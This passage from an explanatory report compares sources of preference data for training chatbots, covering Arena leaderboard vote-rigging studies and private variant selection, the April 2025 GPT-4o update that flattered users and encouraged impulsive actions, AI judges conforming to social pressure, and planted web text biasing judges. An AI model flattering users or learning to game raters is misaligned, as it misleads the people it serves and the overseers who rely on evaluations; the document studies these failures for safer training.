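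Visitors to Arena can't see how others voted on an answer, so a fake vote doesn't attract real ones as it can on a forum. But a high score is valuable. Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). People also bet on the rankings, so even someone with no connection to a developer could profit from fake votes. Struct's *will xai have the best ai model on october 31* shows $240,000 in trading on whether xAI would rank first on that day in 2025.

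Two teams tested how many fake votes it would take to change the site's rankings. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that roughly a thousand could do so in an offline copy of the site. That figure counts only votes in comparisons that include the promoted model, which would be about one in a hundred. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, note that gaining one place this way could take over 10,000 votes in total. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, they found a more efficient strategy that needed only hundreds. In one demonstration, a model rose 15 places.

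These results show that the rankings were vulnerable, not that anyone had rigged them. Min and colleagues warned the operators in September 2024. The site already limited how fast people could vote and looked for bots and malicious users. The first team worked with its developers to add more defences. The simulations can't show how many fake votes would get past these defences.

Developers can also improve their scores without fake votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. A company could publish only the best-scoring variant. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

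To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena publicly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is true, but a company that picks its best result benefits from that noise. The margins suggest a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average.

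The two sides disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues' simulations give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. For example, if a model gets as many votes after its release as it got in testing, a 22-point advantage from luck falls to 11. But a company can announce its score on the first day, when the advantage is largest.

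Arena also argued that choosing the best of several variants is useful because it helps companies find their best model. That depends on whether Arena's voters want what other users want. In April 2025, Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Surge AI says this model responded to a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge also disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it checked, about the rate that coin tosses would produce. Either many votes contained little information or Surge was judging by very different standards. Surge sells human-rated data, so it benefits if people distrust free votes.

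Arena data can affect training as well as rankings. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that a language model, rather than people, judges the answers to that test's 500 questions. The result still suggests that models can learn the tastes of Arena's voters, or of a judge that imitates them, without becoming more useful in general.

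Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Arena put the share for open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of undercounting them. Much of the difference comes from definitions, because the researchers counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and including them raises the total to 38.6%. Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for.

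Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, adopts some of the critics' suggestions. The site now publishes a list of retired models, and it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Companies can still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Willison had complained that the operators' first reply ignored the main issue, that companies could hide their worse scores. Under the new policy, companies gain less from doing this, but they still can.

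### Ratings from a chatbot's own users

Many chatbots let users rate replies with a thumbs up or down. These users have real questions and don't see how others rated the same reply, but their ratings still contributed to one of the best-known failures of preference training.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

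The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI says a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings are often useful. But people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial separately, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

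OpenAI's checks before release mostly failed to detect the problem. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

This could happen without herding or planted votes. Users may have sincerely liked each flattering reply, so their ratings could meet the benchmark of independent judgment and still lead to a model that served them badly. A rating given seconds after a reply can't show whether the advice worked out. Testing the update on a small group didn't help because the test measured the same kind of immediate approval as the ratings.

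### Letting another model judge

Lambert says many teams new to preference training choose AI feedback, or use existing reward models, to avoid collecting human data from scratch. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used 16 models from several companies as judges, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen. It gave them nearly the same instructions it gave its human raters, along with up to eight labelled examples.

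AI judges have biases too. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites tests from 2023 in which the effect of an answer's position on GPT-4 and Claude ranged from 25% to 75%. The gap among its own paid raters was about 5 percentage points. Newer models may be less biased, and a developer can show the judge each pair in both orders and discard the pair if the verdict changes.

AI judges can also conform to a crowd. Wu tested 15 of them and found that nearly all did so under explicit social pressure. Wu also swapped the judges' earlier choices. They usually detected the swaps while their own reasoning was still visible, but missed more than half once it was removed. A developer who uses AI to judge forum comments should therefore first remove the scores and other readers' reactions.

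What the judge learned in pretraining is harder to remove. Waight and colleagues showed that training on state media can shift a model's political answers, and such a model may also favour the same views when judging. Suppose planted web text leads a judge to choose the reply that praises a certain company in 53% of otherwise equal pairs, about the same bias as remained after instruction tuning in Graf and colleagues' experiment. A reward model trained on these labels would add ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12 to the reward for such praise. With the reward weight β at 5, the share of answers containing it would rise from 1% to 1.8%.

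Using several models as judges reduces errors peculiar to one model, but not errors they all learned from the same web pages. It is still unclear how much of a judge's bias comes from planted text or distorted votes.

AI opinions may also be less varied than people's. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle personal data, 30% of the presumed human answers included a request to delete it, compared with 11% of the suspected AI answers. The suspected AI answers were also more alike. An AI judge used in place of these people could give too little weight to deletion, which many of them cared about.

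### How the sources compare

The ratings in this table are rough judgments, since no study has compared all five sources on the same pairs of answers.

| Source | Independence | Representativeness | Resistance to planted input | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum votes | Low, because position and scores influence voters | Active voters on a few sites | Low, because fake votes are cheap and can attract real ones | Free in older public datasets, but newer Reddit data requires a licence |
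| Paid raters | High, unless they consult AI or each other | A small workforce following instructions | High against outsiders, lower against raters with several accounts | High |
| Public arenas | High for each vote | People who choose to test chatbots | Moderate, because the site can limit fake votes but companies can select their best scores | Low per vote, since visitors are unpaid |
| Users' ratings | High, but based on immediate reactions | Users who bother to rate replies | Uncertain, though the company can check accounts | Low once a product has many users |
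| AI feedback | High if the judge sees no votes, but different judges may share errors | Nobody directly | No fake voters, but planted web text may affect the judge | Low |

Because the sources fail in different ways, developers can use one to check another. If users give a reply a thumbs up but paid raters who didn't write the prompt prefer a blunter one, flattery is a likely explanation. If AI judges consistently favour a brand that blind human raters don't, the developer should check the judges' training data for material about that brand. A developer with a limited budget could use cheap sources for most labels and pay people to judge the pairs on which those sources disagree, plus a random sample of the rest to catch errors the sources share.
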